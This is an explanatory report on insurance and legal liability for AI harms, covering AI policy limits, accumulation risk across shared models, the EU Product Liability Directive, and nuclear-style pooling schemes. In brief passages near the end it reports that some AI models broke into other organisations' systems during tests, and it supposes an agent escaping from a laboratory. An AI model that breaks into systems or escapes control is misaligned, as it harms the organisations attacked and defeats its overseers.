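The $50 million limit was the highest in mid-2026, and no larger one appears to have reached the market since. It would have covered Tesla's $42.57 million share of the compensatory damages in the Benavides case, but not a judgment several times larger. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by AIUC, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that current limits are a tenth to a hundredth of what the largest companies will want. They think cover in the billions of dollars is possible by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards.

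Insurers have little claims history to work from. By May 2026 Armilla and AIUC had been selling cover for less than two years, and Munich Re does not publish its losses. The size of future awards is also uncertain. In a list of AI scenarios, the Lloyd's Market Association (2026) warns that courts might award much higher damages for an AI error than for a human one. The scenarios include a factory fire that spreads to neighbouring premises, contaminated food and a suicide after a chatbot conversation.

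More years of data would help less here than in other kinds of insurance, because the product keeps changing. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, an agent insured in January could handle tasks eight times as long by the following January, and its owner might give it riskier work.

Some insurers test the AI system instead. Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, told Thaler (2025) that the company can estimate a model's probability of failing without years of claims. AIUC's standard requires new tests every quarter. A test can show how often an agent errs, but not how badly an error will hurt someone or whether a court will blame the firm. Testing rewards prevention if safer systems get lower premiums, as AIUC intends. But Trout and colleagues note that insurers can refuse a claim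 if a certificate has lapsed, so a firm whose agent failed its latest test might lose its cover just when an injury became more likely.

The hardest problem is accumulation, where one fault causes losses under many policies at once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply more than 80 per cent of the models that businesses rent for their own software, according to Trout and colleagues. An insurer with $100 million of capital might sell 400 firms a $10 million policy each, for $150,000 a year. If each firm has a 1 per cent chance of a full loss and the losses are unrelated, the insurer expects to pay out $40 million of its $60 million in premiums. But if 160 of the firms use the same model and a faulty update causes a full loss at a quarter of them, the insurer owes $400 million and fails. With a limit of $1 million per policy, it would owe $40 million, which its capital could cover.

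Selling more policies does not spread the risk, since the new customers rent the same few models. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers this kind of loss across an insurer's whole business. They regard such losses as the one new problem AI poses for insurance, and conclude that customers would not pay a premium large enough to cover the worst case. Testudo's chief executive told Ross (2026) that the company asks which model a customer uses before quoting a price, so it can at least count how many customers use each one. Losses too large for private insurers would need a shared pool or a government guarantee, as nuclear power does.

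### Excluding failures of the underlying model

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers control accumulation by excluding losses from failures of the upstream model, including its hallucinations, outages and defects. This exclusion would protect the insurer in the example from the $400 million bill. It could also remove much of the coverage a buyer wanted from an AI policy, because a small firm usually rents its model and many of the tool's mistakes come from that model.

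Founder Shield's example of a covered injury is a telehealth chatbot that misses a dangerous drug interaction and puts a patient in hospital. Suppose the patient's damages are $3 million. The clinic has $500,000 of its own and a CGL policy with CG 40 47, so it has bought a $5 million generative AI policy with an upstream exclusion. If the clinic loaded an out-of-date drug list, its AI insurer pays the $3 million. If the list was correct and the model ignored it, the insurer can refuse to pay, and the patient collects at most $500,000 from the clinic.

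The patient could also sue the model's developer, but would have to prove that the developer was liable. The clinic may be unable to pass the cost on to the developer because, according to Leung and colleagues, developers promise to reimburse business customers only for narrow kinds of claim and will not accept open-ended liability for what customers build.

To tell the two causes apart, an investigator needs a record of the model's version, the clinic's instructions, the drug list the chatbot consulted and its exact reply. Trout and colleagues say that without such logs it is often impossible to distinguish a model's hallucination from a customer's configuration error. Running the chatbot again may not identify the cause, because the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model by then.

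Missing logs would at first favour the clinic, since the insurer has to prove that the exclusion applies. Insurers can reverse that advantage through the contract. The report suggests they consider requiring a technical investigation before settling any major claim. A clinic without records might then be unable to collect even for its own mistake, which would give firms a reason to keep logs.

A less drastic option is to cap the total an insurer pays for any one model failure. With a $100 million cap, the 40 firms in the earlier example would each receive $2.5 million instead of nothing. Leung and colleagues expect caps and upstream exclusions to be among the first signs that insurers are taking accumulation seriously.

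### Whether firms want the cover

Cover may also be scarce because few firms are trying to buy it. In Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* (2026), Ryan Griffin, a cyber insurance broker, argues that existing policies already cover most AI losses and that demand lags because "the losses haven't materialized at scale". Even Chubb, which has filed its own AI exclusions, tells clients that many AI incidents will look like familiar claims for negligent advice or bodily injury.

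Griffin overstates the case by saying that tech E&O and directors' and officers' policies have no AI exclusions, since Berkley wrote one for both. But the argument is strong for physical harm, because a contractor whose CGL policy has no AI exclusion would gain little from a second policy covering the same injury.

Sellers of AI cover cite surveys as evidence of demand. Armilla cites one by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, in which nine in ten of 600 corporate buyers signalled a need for generative AI cover. The survey does not show how many would pay the premium. The number of policies sold would be better evidence, and Trout and colleagues want regulators to collect it.

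Low demand and accumulation may both restrict cover, and they need different remedies. If firms see no need for cover, a large uninsured injury would bring in buyers. Griffin expects such a loss, and expects insurers to respond with more exclusions, as they did after NotPetya. If accumulation is the main constraint, more buyers would increase insurers' exposure to the same three developers, and policy limits would stay low.

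## The EU Product Liability Directive: wider liability without compulsory insurance

Firms might buy more insurance if the people they harm could sue them more easily. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) makes it easier for people hurt by defective products to sue, and it now counts software as a product. It replaces a 1985 directive and takes effect through national laws that each member state must pass.

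The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", but the old rules cover only products placed on the market before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product first sold on 9 December itself. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May.

### Who can claim, and for what

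Under the Directive, a manufacturer is liable if its product was less safe than the public is entitled to expect and this caused the harm, even if the manufacturer was careful. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the Directive's introduction treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. American courts have not settled either point.

The Directive does not count information as a product, so the developer of a chatbot that gives dangerous advice could argue that the advice, rather than the software, caused the harm. The Directive also excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into a product for sale is liable for the software's defects.

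Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, the loss of private data, and damage to property unless the claimant used it exclusively for work. The delivery driver in the warehouse fire could sue under these rules. The steel mill, and the neighbour if the building was purely commercial, would instead need a claim in contract or under national negligence law.

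National law determines how much compensation is owed for pain and suffering. Member states can no longer cap a firm's total liability, which the 1985 directive allowed them to do for injuries from identical products.

When judges decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after the sale. A manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" stays liable for the harm that behaviour causes. It also cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was an update, a missing safety update or other software under its control. An owner who ignores an available update may lose some or all of the compensation.

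Victims normally have ten years to sue after a product goes on the market, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten years, because the law then treats the product as new. A boiler sold in 2024 could probably come under the new rules if an update in 2027 changed its purpose and made it more dangerous.

A firm is still not liable if it never put the product on the market, or if obeying the law caused the defect. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the firm controlled the product. AI developers will probably rely on this "development risk" defence, since they often cannot predict what their systems will do. But a developer that can still send updates must keep up with research after the sale, and the defence does not cover a defect that somebody else's test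 would have revealed.

### Which countries have passed laws

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass laws implementing the directive. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of all 27 by the law firm Reed Smith, found that by late summer Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve others had prepared bills. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

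Slovakia has since passed its law, according to another law firm's survey, Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law in October, as the governing coalition announced in *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). At least five countries are therefore ready, but Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania were not as of late November. Sweden's new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks late, according to the Riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

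A delay can hurt victims, because people generally cannot sue a private company under a directive that their country has not yet put into law. Bulgaria's draft would avoid this by applying retroactively to products launched from 9 December. Elsewhere, a victim may have only the 1985 rules and perhaps a claim against the government for the delay.

National laws will also differ a little. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to reject the development risk defence, while Germany keeps it for most products.

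### A fire in a family home

Suppose a family in Slovakia buys a gas boiler in 2027. Its AI controller, made by a small software firm, learns when people are at home and adjusts the burner. In January 2028 the firm sends out an update, and one night the controller runs the burner until the boiler overheats and sets fire to the house. Damages for the mother's burns come to €700,000, and the fire destroys €300,000 worth of the house and its contents. The family also loses the boiler and cameras that the father used only for his photography business, together worth €20,000, which the Directive does not cover.

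Under the 1985 directive, the family had to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Its best evidence would be a charred boiler and records on the software firm's servers. The boiler's maker could also argue that the boiler was safe when it left the factory, before the update.

| Question | 1985 directive | 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is the AI a product? | As part of the boiler, yes; sold separately, disputed | Yes |
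| Can the family get the software's records? | Depends on national law | Yes, once its claim is plausible |
| Who proves the defect? | The family | The court presumes it after an obvious malfunction, a breach of safety rules or a refusal to disclose evidence |
| Who proves that the defect caused the fire? | The family | The court presumes it if such defects typically cause fires |
| Does an update after the sale excuse the maker? | It could | No, if the maker controls the software |
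| Which property counts? | Mainly private property, above €500 | Anything not used exclusively for work |

The family would first show that the fire started in the boiler. The court would then presume a defect, because a boiler that burns down a house in ordinary use has obviously malfunctioned, like the exploding glass bottle in the Directive's example.

If the fire left the cause unclear, the family could ask the court to order the companies to release the temperature logs and the update's test results. The court would presume that a firm's product was defective if the firm failed to produce them, so keeping no records is riskier than it was for the steel mill. If the evidence were still too technical, the family would only have to show that a defect was likely and that it probably caused the fire, without explaining how the AI worked. The companies could try to disprove each presumption,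 for instance by showing that a gas leak started the fire.

### Pursuing the supply chain

Now suppose the software firm has €80,000 and no liability insurance. If the boiler maker built the controller into its product, this hardly matters to the family, because the boiler maker is liable for defective components too. The family can claim the full €1 million from either company. In the Texas example, the patient lost $4 million because each defendant owed only its own share.

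If the boiler maker is outside the EU, the family can also sue the importer and any authorised representative, a firm in the EU that the maker has appointed to act for it. If there is neither, the family can sue a company that stores and ships the boilers. A shop is liable only if no such firm can be identified and the shop does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked by the family. The same applies to some online marketplaces.

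But if the family downloaded the controller on its own, the boiler maker is not responsible for that software merely because its boiler could connect to it.

| How the AI came to control the boiler | Whom the family can sue over the software | What it can collect |
|---|---|---|
| An EU boiler maker built it in | Boiler maker, software firm | €1 million, if the boiler maker can pay |
| A boiler maker outside the EU built it in | The same, plus the importer and authorised representative, or else the shipping company | €1 million, if any of them can pay |
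| The family bought it from an EU software firm | Software firm | €80,000 |
| The family installed a volunteer's free program | Nobody under the Directive | Nothing |

In the last two cases the family could still argue that the boiler itself was defective. Judges must consider how other products might foreseeably affect the boiler, and one that accepts outside commands should perhaps have a temperature cut-off that no software can override. If the software firm had built its controller on a large company's AI model, the family might also sue that company as the maker of a defective component. The company could reply that the fault lay in the software firm's design.

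A home insurer that had paid the claim for the house would compete with the mother for the software firm's €80,000. If they shared it in proportion to their losses, she would get €56,000, or 8 per cent of her damages, although public healthcare would cover much of her treatment.

After paying the family, the boiler maker can normally try to recover the money from the software firm. But it may agree in advance not to if the software firm is small, which generally means fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in yearly turnover or assets. The agreement cannot reduce what the family receives. Under such an agreement, if the family sues only the boiler maker, the software firm pays nothing even though its update caused the fire. The boiler maker therefore has good reason to test updates before they reach its customers.

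### Whether insurance will pay

The Directive does not require any of these firms to have insurance, so a small software firm can sell a heating controller in 2027 without cover and still comply. The Directive allows countries to compensate victims when the liable firm is insolvent, "preferably" without public money, but Wolf Theiss reports that Slovakia has set up no scheme for this. The Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance by December 2030 and every five years after that.

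If a firm has cover, its insurer may bear the extra liability without any change to the policy wording. A policy that pays whatever the firm legally owes for injury will also pay when a court presumes that the product was defective. The insurer can respond by raising the premium.

Some of the new liability may fall outside existing policies. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their product liability, cyber and technology errors and omissions policies cover lost data, psychological injury and claims against the wider range of firms that victims can now sue. A company that ships boilers for a foreign manufacturer may have insured its warehouse and vans but not claims over defective boilers. A boiler maker may need its insurer's consent before agreeing not to pursue its software supplier, because the insurer could otherwise have recovered money from that supplier.

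Hacking could produce the largest gap. If a hacker exploits a security flaw in the boiler, the maker still owes the family full compensation, with no reduction for the hacker's role. A liability policy with a total cyber exclusion, such as the LMA's Canadian form, would cover none of that compensation.

It is too early to know how European insurers will rewrite their policies. In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice for insurance brokers, warned on 1 December that the new law may leave businesses with gaps in their cover and urged brokers to act. The warning also helps to sell insurance, but the examples of data and hacking suggest it is justified.

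### The proposals to require insurance

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission for a law that would have made insurance compulsory for some AI. Under the draft in its resolution, operators of AI systems on a high-risk list would have been liable without fault, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. They would also have had to carry insurance covering those amounts. Parliament modelled the requirement on compulsory motor insurance and rejected a taxpayer-funded EU compensation fund.

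The caps supported the insurance requirement, because an insurer can price a risk more easily when it knows the maximum it could owe. If the list had included home heating, the software firm would probably have counted as an operator, since it continued to run and update the controller. Its insurer would then have paid the mother's €700,000 and the €300,000 for the house.

Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, and the Commission did not adopt Parliament's draft. The AI liability directive that the Commission proposed in September 2022 would have helped victims sue over somebody's fault by giving them access to evidence about high-risk AI and presuming that the fault had caused the AI's harmful output. It did not require insurance, and the Commission would have reviewed the need for insurance only years after the law took effect.

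The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw this proposal too, and the review of insurance was dropped with it. According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the withdrawal was part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

The case for compulsory insurance is strongest where the family can sue only a software firm that cannot pay a judgment, because unlimited liability then does little to compensate the mother or deter the firm. In 2019, an expert group advising the Commission similarly thought compulsory insurance more suitable the more frequent or severe the harm, and the less able the operator was to pay for it.

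One argument against compulsory insurance is that nobody knows what the premium should be. If one AI firm in 500 caused a €1 million loss each year, claims would average €2,000 a firm, which most start-ups could afford. If it were one in 20, they would average €50,000. An insurer with no claims history might base its premium on the higher figure or refuse to sell cover. Firms that could not find cover would have to close, so insurers would in effect decide who could sell AI. The European Parliament itself worried in 2020 that high premiums would hold back research.

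A narrower duty to insure would avoid some of these problems. Lawmakers could limit it to firms that sell software for controlling physical equipment directly to the public, because when a manufacturer has built the AI into a boiler or a car, the victim can usually sue a larger company. Like compulsory motor insurance, the duty would not need a cap on liability.

The European Parliament discussed AI liability again on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, said that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. The AI Act sets safety requirements and fines, but fines do not compensate injured people. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a new act to cover testing and development as well. The Product Liability Directive may not cover damage by an agent that escapes from a laboratory,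 because its developer can argue that it never put the agent on the market. All the arguments Stanciuc reports were about who should be liable, and none addressed whether the liable firm should have to be insured.

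## Nuclear power's insurance scheme as a model for AI developers

A legal duty to carry insurance helps victims only if insurers will sell enough of it, and the largest AI developers already seem unable to buy as much as they might need. Several researchers want to borrow from the scheme that the United States set up for nuclear power in 1957, when insurers would cover only part of the damage a reactor could do.

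### What the developers have

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured cover of up to $300 million for "emerging AI risks" with help from the insurance broker Aon. One person told the newspaper that the real figure was much lower, but all its sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential claims, according to a Reuters summary in Insurance Journal. The lawsuits behind the story were about copyright, and it isn't clear whether an injured person could collect from the cover.

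*OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (Dey, 2025) reports that OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money, possibly in a "captive", an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive brings in no outside money, but its funds are already there when a claim arrives, which is an advantage over paying from general funds, as Tesla does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Aon did not immediately comment, and Reuters could not verify the story.

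The newspaper's source had said that Anthropic was using some of its own money for potential settlements, and this part of the account has since held up. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and the filing showed that insurance had not fully paid for its $1.5 billion settlement with authors, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic also disclosed that it had promised to reimburse others for some claims with no upper limit.

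Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise for a severe AI incident. Companies list every risk they can think of in these filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warnings are weaker evidence than the settlement that insurers did not fully pay.

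How much of the harm $300 million would cover depends on the catastrophe. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The Miami jury awarded Naibel Benavides's parents $59 million. At that rate, $300 million would compensate the families of five people.

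Trout and colleagues call a loss "societal-scale" if it exceeds roughly $50 billion. OpenAI's reported insurance would pay 0.6 per cent of a $50 billion loss. They put the direct cost of the attacks of 11 September 2001 at $14 billion for the lives lost and $42 billion for property, in 2026 dollars. For a pandemic that someone creates with AI's help, they use Covid-19 as the comparison, which caused more than $10 trillion of health-related losses in the United States alone. These disasters had other causes, so the figures don't show how likely AI is to cause one. OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors by October 2025, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), so it could pay far more than its insurers, but only if it had not already spent the money.

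### The Price-Anderson Act, step by step

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recounts that before 1957, American utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which makes a reactor's owner responsible for all nuclear damage to the public. After a severe release, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences. Victims do not have to find out whether a pump's manufacturer or a contractor was at fault, whereas the patient with the faulty surgical software would have to find out who was.

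The owner must first buy as much private liability insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million for each site. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. At that rate, a site's premiums would take about 450 years to add up to one full payout, before expenses.

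If the damage exceeds $500 million, every owner of a large reactor in the country has to contribute, however well it runs its own plant. Each owes at most about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5 per cent surcharge. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the first $500 million and the owners' contributions total about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Owners pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting their full contributions would take more than six years.

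The $16.3 billion is also the limit on what the industry owes for an accident at one reactor. If damages exceed that amount, Congress decides whether to pay the rest, and the Act does not say where the money would come from. Victims are less certain of being paid than Trout and colleagues imply when they describe this as a layer of government insurance.

| Damage to the public | Plant's own insurance | Charges on all reactor owners | Left for Congress to decide |
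|---|---|---|---|
| $71 million | $71 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $4 billion | $500 million | $3.5 billion, or $37 million a reactor | Nothing |
| $90 billion, from one reactor | $500 million | $15.8 billion | $73.7 billion |
| $90 billion, from three reactors at one site | $500 million | $47.3 billion | $42.2 billion |

The last row resembles the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, where three reactors released radiation and the damage has exceeded $90 billion. The limit is higher in that row because owners would pay a separate charge for each of the three reactors.

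Insurers paid the $71 million in the first row for claims and legal costs after the worst accident at an American nuclear power plant, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They had $140 million available. Their adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and paid more than 600 people and families for lost wages. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. No accident since 1957 has used up a site's own insurance, so owners have never had to pay the shared charge, and nobody knows how smoothly collecting it would go.

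Outside the nuclear scheme, every property and liability policy in the United States excludes nuclear accidents. On paper, these exclusions are as severe as ISO's generative AI exclusion, CG 40 47. But a plant's neighbour whose home policy excludes radiation can claim under Price-Anderson, while someone hurt by the contractor's wall has no such scheme.

### The mutual and the inspectors

Price-Anderson compensates only the public. After Three Mile Island, the NRC worried that an owner might be unable to afford to clean up its own site, and it now requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for that purpose. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is the only company that provides it. NEIL is a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, so the utilities in effect insure one another.

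The industry also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, nine months after the accident. The institute sends teams, which include staff from other utilities, to inspect and grade each plant. NEIL considers the grades when it sets premiums, so the owner of a badly run plant pays more for insurance. Other owners also have a reason to press for improvements, because they might have to help pay for an accident there.

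Private insurers put considerable effort into pricing each nuclear site, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, and the business has been profitable. But their coverage is capped, so American Nuclear Insurers would lose $500 million whether an accident cost $1 billion or $100 billion. It therefore has little financial reason to study accidents of the larger size.

### Proposals to copy it

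Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argued that lawmakers should assign liability for AI catastrophes clearly and make insurance compulsory. Insurers would then study the risks and, alongside regulators, press for safer designs. Trout later joined the AI insurer AIUC, and states in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that the earlier research was complete by then and that AIUC did not fund it.

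Trout and colleagues published their report in July 2026, when its lead author worked for AIUC, a company that stands to gain if governments and developers follow the report's advice. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the co-authors, though they did not necessarily endorse everything in it. The final part of the report covers losses too large for ordinary insurance.

One recommendation is a mutual like NEIL, through which the leading developers would insure each other. Established insurers would contribute expertise but not most of the money. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, who all work for AIUC, adds that the mutual could enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pay for shared research. If five members each paid in $500 million a year, the mutual would have only $2.5 billion after the first year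 and $25 billion after ten years without a claim.

An article in Lawfare describes another proposal, known to lawyers as shared residual liability, that would work without an insurer. Developers would jointly pay any catastrophic damages that the responsible company could not afford, much as insurers in each American state help to pay the claims of one that fails. Each company would then benefit from its rivals' safety, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that this would encourage companies to share alignment research, which is research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

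Developers could also raise money from investors through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes, as Reti and Weil (2026) propose in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*. Suppose investors put $500 million into a trust for three years and the developer pays them $50 million a year on top of ordinary interest. If a defined AI catastrophe happens, the trust pays its victims. If not, the investors get their money back. Investors would charge a careless developer more, which Reti and Weil think would push developers to improve safety. Trout and colleagues agree that the bonds could bring in money but doubt that they would be priced reliably, because the developer knows much more about its models than the investors do. Such bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of the cover in the cyber insurance market.

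Trout and colleagues want the government to commit in advance to covering losses above all of this. In return, it could demand security measures and a share of the premiums. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of AI models, which would help them price the risk.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of the report's co-authors, has a different remedy for losses that nobody will insure. Courts would use punitive damages to charge developers for catastrophes that nearly happened. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been far worse, the award would reflect the larger risk:

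punitive damages = (chance of the catastrophe × uninsurable loss) ÷ chance of the smaller accident

Suppose a model has a flaw that, if the model is released, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe that neither the developer nor an insurer could pay for. The expected loss to everyone else is $1 billion. If the same flaw has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident, punitive damages of $10 billion for that accident would mean the developer faces an expected penalty of $1 billion when deciding whether to release the model. The developer would then have a reason to fix the flaw even though it could never pay for the catastrophe.

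Legal limits on punitive damages are an obstacle. If the smaller accident caused $50 million of harm, Florida's usual limit of three times compensatory damages would allow only $150 million, and the US Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten times compensatory damages or more would be constitutional. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Trout and colleagues note that some scholars would instead restrict or abolish punitive damages for AI catastrophes, to make the remaining liability easier to insure.

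### Reactors and copies

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that nuclear power is the closest parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines. Critics of nuclear comparisons object that a nuclear weapon has one controller and clear physical constraints, which AI lacks. The paper answers that its comparison is with power stations, but much of the objection applies to that comparison too. A reactor needs a licence, so the NRC can stop an owner from operating without insurance. No American regulator licenses AI developers, and anyone can copy and run a published model. A foreign developer might contribute nothing to an American insurance pool even if its model caused harm in the United States.

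The source of the harm is also harder to establish with AI. A radioactive release comes from a known plant, and instruments can trace it. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, while Anthropic itself was running them. If a customer's agent had broken in, the developer, the customer and the organisation with weak security could all share the blame. Price-Anderson avoids such disputes by making the plant's owner pay. The same rule for AI would make developers pay for their customers' carelessness, and a factory that bought a badly designed controller would have less reason to test it.

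Insurers and victims would also have to agree on what counts as an AI accident, a difficulty that *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises. In the steel mill example, experts could argue for years over whether the controller or the furnace's worn lining was to blame. A narrow definition would exclude some victims, and a broad one could make the fund liable for ordinary industrial accidents.

The shared charge depends on having many contributors. Five developers would each have to pay $3 billion to match the $15 billion that 95 reactors provide. Anthropic could perhaps manage that, since EconoTimes gives its revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion, although it also reported a large loss. After Three Mile Island, utilities could still sell electricity from their other plants, but an AI catastrophe might frighten off every developer's customers and investors at once, just when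 the charge fell due. Money a mutual had already collected would then be worth much more than a promise to contribute.

AI developers also compete directly with each other, whereas most American utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies and lost little by letting a neighbour's engineers inspect their control rooms. OpenAI would be more reluctant to show Anthropic how its safeguards fail, so a mutual insurer would probably need its own inspectors and strict confidentiality.

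Most of the AI proposals also leave out the part of the nuclear scheme that worked best at Three Mile Island, the site's ordinary liability insurance. It paid families' living expenses long before the shared charge would have applied. A developers' mutual that covered only losses above $1 billion would pay nothing to the clinic's patient with $3 million of damages.

### Whether a cap subsidises accidents

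Critics of Price-Anderson argue that the cap is a subsidy. They say it makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is, because owners bear only part of the cost of a disaster and pay less for insurance than they would if they had to cover the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get a guaranteed fund, probably sooner than through ordinary lawsuits, at little cost to taxpayers. Trout and colleagues add that governments end up paying after a huge disaster regardless of the law, so it is better to set conditions and collect fees beforehand. They report that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest amount overall. The federal backstop for terrorism insurance, which Congress created after 2001, does not collect fees beforehand, and there is evidence that it has made policyholders less careful.

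The supporters' argument is strongest when the company could not have paid the full damages anyway. A utility worth $5 billion would go bankrupt in a $16 billion accident, and its victims do better with a shared fund and a cap than with an unlimited claim against a bankrupt firm. The largest AI developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If one of them caused $90 billion of damage, a $16.3 billion cap could spare it from paying damages it could afford.

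Lawmakers could cap only the other developers' contributions and leave the responsible company's liability unlimited. Germany did something similar for nuclear power. Its reactor operators had unlimited liability but had to guarantee €2.5 billion, most of it through an agreement among the big utilities to support one another. Under such a rule, an AI developer that caused a catastrophe could still lose everything it had, but its competitors would know the most they could owe.

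## What uninsured liability does to spending on safety

A firm can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of damages above that amount gives it no extra reason to prevent an accident. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. That person has the same reason to be careful as someone who could cause only $30,000 of harm, and the victim would bear the other $70,000.

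### A $50,000 precaution

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, states the problem as a formula. A firm with assets *a*, which could cause harm *h*, chooses the amount of care *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*h*, *a*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident when the firm spends *x* on care, and min(*h*, *a*) is the smaller of the harm *h* and the firm's assets *a*. The expected cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*, because someone bears the whole harm even when the firm can't pay for all of it.

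Suppose a software firm sells a battery controller that has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a fire that does $10 million of harm. The firm could pay engineers $50,000 a year to test every update, which would cut the chance to 1 per cent. The tests would prevent $100,000 of expected harm a year, so they are worth paying for.

| The firm's position | Expected yearly cost without tests | Expected yearly cost with tests | Does it test? |
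|---|---|---|---|
| More than $10 million of assets, no insurance | $200,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
| $1 million of assets, no insurance | $20,000 | $60,000 | No |
| $1 million of assets, compulsory full cover, lower premium for firms that test | $200,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
| $1 million of assets, compulsory full cover, same premium for all | $200,000 | $250,000 | No |

Testing saves the uninsured small firm only $10,000 a year in expected losses, a tenth of the total saving. Under strict liability, where a firm pays even if it was careful, it would need $5 million in assets before testing was worth the cost. Under a negligence rule, where a firm is liable only if it was careless, $2.5 million would be enough if a court regarded the tests as reasonable care, because a firm that tested would owe nothing after a fire. Shavell therefore considers the problem less severe under negligence. A firm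 with $3 million would test under negligence but not under strict liability, which is closer to the EU's new Product Liability Directive.

Insurance corrects the incentive to test only if the premium depends on testing. An insurer that cannot tell which firms test has to charge them all $200,000, so a firm that pays for testing gets no reduction in its premium. This weakening of care by insurance is called moral hazard. The flat premium gives a firm less reason to test than having no insurance, since an uninsured firm would spend up to $10,000 to cut the risk by one percentage point. Insurers often deal with moral hazard by making the customer pay the first part of each loss. Here that part would have to exceed $5 million to make testing worthwhile, and the firm has only $1 million.

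A flat premium still does some good because it affects whether the firm sells the controller at all. If the controller's total benefit is $100,000 a year, the controller does more harm than good, but the uninsured firm would still sell it because its own expected loss is $20,000. If the law made the firm pay $200,000 for insurance first, it would withdraw the product.

### Why the firm will not insure itself

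The small firm has little reason to buy this cover unless it is required to. Even if it tests its software and pays an exactly fair premium of $100,000, nine-tenths of the premium covers damages that it could never have paid itself. Shavell found that a firm indifferent to risk would buy no cover in this position. A cautious firm would buy full cover if its assets were above a certain level and none if they were below it.

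Many small firms carry a commercial general liability (CGL) policy, often because a customer or landlord demands one. A policy with a $1 million limit weakens their incentive to prevent smaller accidents but barely affects their incentive to prevent very large ones. If an accident injures one person and damages come to $700,000, the insurer pays everything and the firm loses little by being careless. A $10 million fire ruins the firm with or without the policy. Shavell notes that the policy still has a small effect in that case, because a firm that has spent money on premiums has less left to lose.

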